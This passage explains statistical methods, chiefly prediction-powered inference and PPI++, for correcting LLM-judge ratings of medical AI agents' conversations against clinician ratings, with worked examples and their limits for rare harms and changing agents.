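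Converted scores are therefore much better for comparing an agent's average with a fixed pass mark, but an individual score can still easily be off by a point or more. Conversion can also do little to correct the order of the answers, because it never places a lower score above a higher one. The order of the eight AI models and ward doctors with the highest scores was already close to the panels' (Kendall's tau 0.78) and changed little after conversion (0.82).

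Second panels of experts also scored 30 of the diagnoses. The converted jury scores matched the original panels' scores about as well as the second panels' scores did, or better. This comparison somewhat favours the jury, because the researchers had adjusted only the jury's scores to fit the original panels'. However, even before the conversion, the jury's ordering was closer to the original panels' ordering than the second panels' was.

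The researchers also looked for dangerous disagreements, in which the original panel gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The jury scored 4.2% of the unsafe diagnoses this much higher and the second panels 16.7%, but the second figure comes from only one or two errors. Some of the jury's disagreements came from panel mistakes or missing information. In one case, the original panel had marked a diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, which it did include. In another, the panel knew that a stroke patient was young, which affected the treatment, but the jury did not have the patient's age.

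### Choosing cases for experts to review

Rouillard and colleagues also used the jury to choose cases for the experts to read. The jury first scored the AI models' diagnoses as if the ward doctors' diagnoses were correct. If every model scored badly on a case, either all the models were wrong or the ward was. The researchers chose 54% of the 300 cases because every model had scored badly on them. The panels disagreed with the ward in 137 of the 300 cases, and disagreement was more likely when the jury's safety score was low.

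A clinic could similarly have clinicians read the conversations in which several judges report a problem or disagree with each other. This would work only for faults that judges can detect. DeLucia and colleagues found that using judges to look for missing information saved clinicians essentially no reading.

The panels disagreed with the ward in 46% of the cases they reviewed. The researchers had looked for disputed cases, which is a good way to find mistakes, but it means the 46% can't be taken as the ward's error rate. The selection could also affect the conversion of the jury's scores, because the researchers fitted it to diagnoses from the same cases. If the jury is harsher on disputed cases than on ordinary ones, the conversion will raise its scores for ordinary cases too much.

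### Correcting the average and leaving the judge alone

Often a clinic only needs to know how common a problem is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method for research in which a model's predictions are cheap and trustworthy measurements are scarce. Here the judge's scores are the predictions and the clinicians' scores are the measurements. The judge scores a large number of conversations, while clinicians and the judge both score a smaller random sample:

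corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (clinician's score − judge's score) on the double-rated set

The estimate has no systematic bias relative to the clinicians' scores, however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise. If the large set has N conversations and the double-rated set has n others, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = variance of the judge's scores / N + variance of (clinician's score − judge's score) / n

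The standard error is the square root of this variance. With clinicians alone, the estimate's variance would be the variance of their scores divided by n. The method therefore helps if N is large and the differences between the clinicians' and the judge's scores vary less than the clinicians' scores.

Suppose a clinic wants to know how often its agent gives unsafe advice. A model judge flags 8% of 10,000 conversations. Clinicians and the judge both read 400 others, chosen at random:

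| | Judge: flagged | Judge: not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians: flagged** | 26 | 22 | 48 |
| **Clinicians: not flagged** | 6 | 346 | 352 |
| **Total** | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The judge missed 22 conversations that clinicians flagged and raised 6 false alarms. The clinicians' rate was (22 − 6) / 400 = 4 percentage points higher than the judge's, so the corrected rate is 8% + 4% = 12%.

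For yes-or-no labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple form of the second variance. It is the share of conversations on which the two disagree, minus the square of the difference between their rates:

28 / 400 − 0.04² = 0.0684

The variance of the judge's labels is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. The variance of the estimate is 0.0736 / 10,000 + 0.0684 / 400 = 0.000178, so the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. With the clinicians' scores alone, the standard error would be √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400), or about 1.6 points.

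| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 conversations | 8% | 0.3 points | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| Clinicians alone, 400 conversations | 12% | 1.6 points | 8.8% to 15.2% |
| Judge corrected by clinicians | 12% | 1.3 points | 9.4% to 14.6% |

The judge's scores alone give the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. Without the judge, clinicians would need to rate about 590 conversations to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

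The judge improves the estimate when the clinicians' sample is unrepresentative by chance. In the example so far, the clinicians' 400 ratings alone also gave 12%. Suppose instead that the 400 happened to include more bad conversations than usual, so that clinicians flagged 56 (14%) and the judge flagged 40 (10%). The clinicians' ratings alone would then overestimate the rate. But the judge flagged only 8% of the large set, which suggests that the sample was worse than average. Adding the 4-point difference between the clinicians and the judge to that 8% still gives 12%.

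### How much clinician time this saves

Combining 400 clinician ratings with the judge's scores gives an estimate as precise as 590 clinician ratings would give alone, a worthwhile but modest gain. Scoring more conversations with the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the set rated by both clinicians and the judge. Even with an unlimited number of judged conversations, the estimate would be only as precise as one from about 620 clinician ratings.

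A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) gives the judge's scores a weight, usually between 0 and 1, depending on how closely they follow the clinicians'. At 0, the method ignores the judge and uses the clinicians' average, so the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from clinicians alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.72, and the 400 clinician ratings would then give an estimate as precise as about 645 would without the judge.

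Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated the most that any such correction can achieve. If r is Pearson's correlation between the judge's scores and the clinicians', then:

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − r²)

The median correlation in the review by Li and colleagues was 0.69, which would make each clinician's rating worth at most 1.9 ratings without the judge. A tenfold gain would require a correlation of about 0.95. Dorner and colleagues also proved that the gain can't exceed a factor of two if the judge is right no more often than the system it is judging. This limit matters when a clinic tests a new agent that is better than any available judge. It matters less if checking an answer is much easier than writing one, as it may be when physicians have already written specific criteria.

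High percentage agreement between a judge and clinicians does not necessarily improve the estimate. If 1% of conversations are unsafe and a judge flags 1% at random, it will agree with clinicians 98% of the time and its overall rate will be right, but its scores won't help correct a clinician-scored sample that happens to contain too many or too few unsafe conversations.

The savings in money can be modest too. At the prices in the Rwandan study, having the model judge all 10,400 conversations would cost about $1,250 and replace about 190 ratings by clinicians, worth $1,750. Those prices were for single answers, and whole conversations would cost more for both the model and the clinicians to rate.

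Retraining the judge first could save more ratings. If retraining halved both the judge's misses and its false alarms, the same 400 ratings would give as precise an estimate as about 1,100. But the clinic would need separate ratings for the training. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the correction is valid only if the judge's scores do not depend on the data used for the correction. A judge tuned on the 400 conversations would make unusually few mistakes on them, so the clinic would correct the judge's scores on other conversations too little.

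### Which conversations clinicians should rate

The double-rated set has to be a random sample of the conversations the clinic wants to evaluate. If clinicians choose short transcripts because they are quicker to read, and the judge misses more problems in long ones, the correction will be too small. The standard error does not account for this bias.

Reading only the flagged conversations would be worse. In the example, the judge flags 800 of the 10,000 conversations, and clinicians would confirm about 650 of these as unsafe. They would never see the 550 or so unsafe conversations that the judge passed.

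Clinicians could rate separate random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, drawn at different rates, and the clinic could weight each group's results by its share of all conversations. With 400 ratings, the best split here is about 50 flagged conversations and 350 unflagged ones, because most of the uncertainty is about what the judge missed. A clinic that wants to find and fix as many mistakes as possible would instead read the flagged conversations first.

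Examples for training a judge should be selected differently. Buckley and colleagues recommend starting with 50 to 100 scored answers that deliberately include weak, middling and strong ones. Such a set helps train a judge to recognize poor answers, but it would badly misrepresent how common they are.

The corrected rate also depends on which clinicians are on the panel. Its standard error accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for the possibility that other clinicians would have flagged different ones.

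### When the agent or the judge changes

Suppose the clinic replaces its agent, and the judge flags 6% of the new agent's conversations. Adding the old correction of 4 points gives 10%, which is lower than the old agent's 12%. But if the new agent's mistakes are harder to spot and the judge now underestimates the rate by 8 points, the true rate is 14%, which is higher than the old agent's.

Another correction makes reuse look safer than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the judge's recall and its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags:

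corrected rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, recall is 26 / 48 = 54.2% and the false-alarm rate is 6 / 352 = 1.7%, which gives (8 − 1.7) / (54.2 − 1.7) = 12% again. The judge's recall and false-alarm rate may not be the same for every agent, so measuring them once may not be enough.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a correction shared between two models can make a comparison of them much less accurate. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, and the wrong result looked statistically convincing because the 95% interval, 19.4 to 49.3 points, excluded zero.

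The judge was much better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Qwen than for Gemma, where it did little better than chance. A correction can't fully make up for a judge this inaccurate. When Fiedler used the PPI++ method with separate labelled answers for each model, Gemma correctly came out ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

A clinic comparing two agents needs clinicians and the model judge to rate the same sample of each agent's conversations. If only the judge changes, the clinic can keep the clinicians' ratings and run the new one on the same conversations, as long as nobody used them to tune the new judge.

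Retrained judges also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to maths problems and tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on newer answers helped in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Medical judges might lose accuracy faster or slower, but PrecepTron's agreement with physicians was measured on answers from 2023 to 2026 and may not hold for next year's agents.

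### Rare harms

The method is least helpful for the most dangerous mistakes, because they are usually rare. If clinicians would flag only 1% of conversations, a random sample of 400 would contain about four such conversations. Clinicians working alone need about 450 ratings to estimate a rate of 12% to within a quarter of its value (3 points either way), and about 6,100 to estimate a rate of 1% with the same relative precision.

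A judge may not reduce that number much. Suppose its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same as in the example, but the true rate falls to 1%. False alarms would then far outnumber the problems it catches, and the differences between the judge's and clinicians' labels would vary more than the clinicians' labels themselves. With the simple correction, 400 clinician ratings would give an estimate only as precise as about 180 would without the judge. Choosing the best weight for the judge's labels, as in PPI++, would make the 400 ratings equivalent to about 455.

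Very small double-rated sets are risky even for common problems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for these corrections, requires at least 15 labelled items because the method can do worse than human ratings alone when very few items are labelled. Fifteen conversations would still be far too few to assess a harm that occurs in 1% of conversations.

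### An unrealistic patient stays unrealistic

All these methods bring a judge's scores closer to those clinicians would give the same transcripts. If the transcripts come from simulated patients, the corrected rate covers only unsafe advice to simulated patients. If the simulated woman with chest pain always mentions without being asked that she takes doxycycline, the judge and the clinicians will both rate the agent as safe, and the correction will not change the score.

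Correcting for differences between simulated and real patients requires conversations with real people. Clinicians could have rated every simulated conversation in the Oxford trial without finding out that real users chose the right level of care less often than simulated users did.
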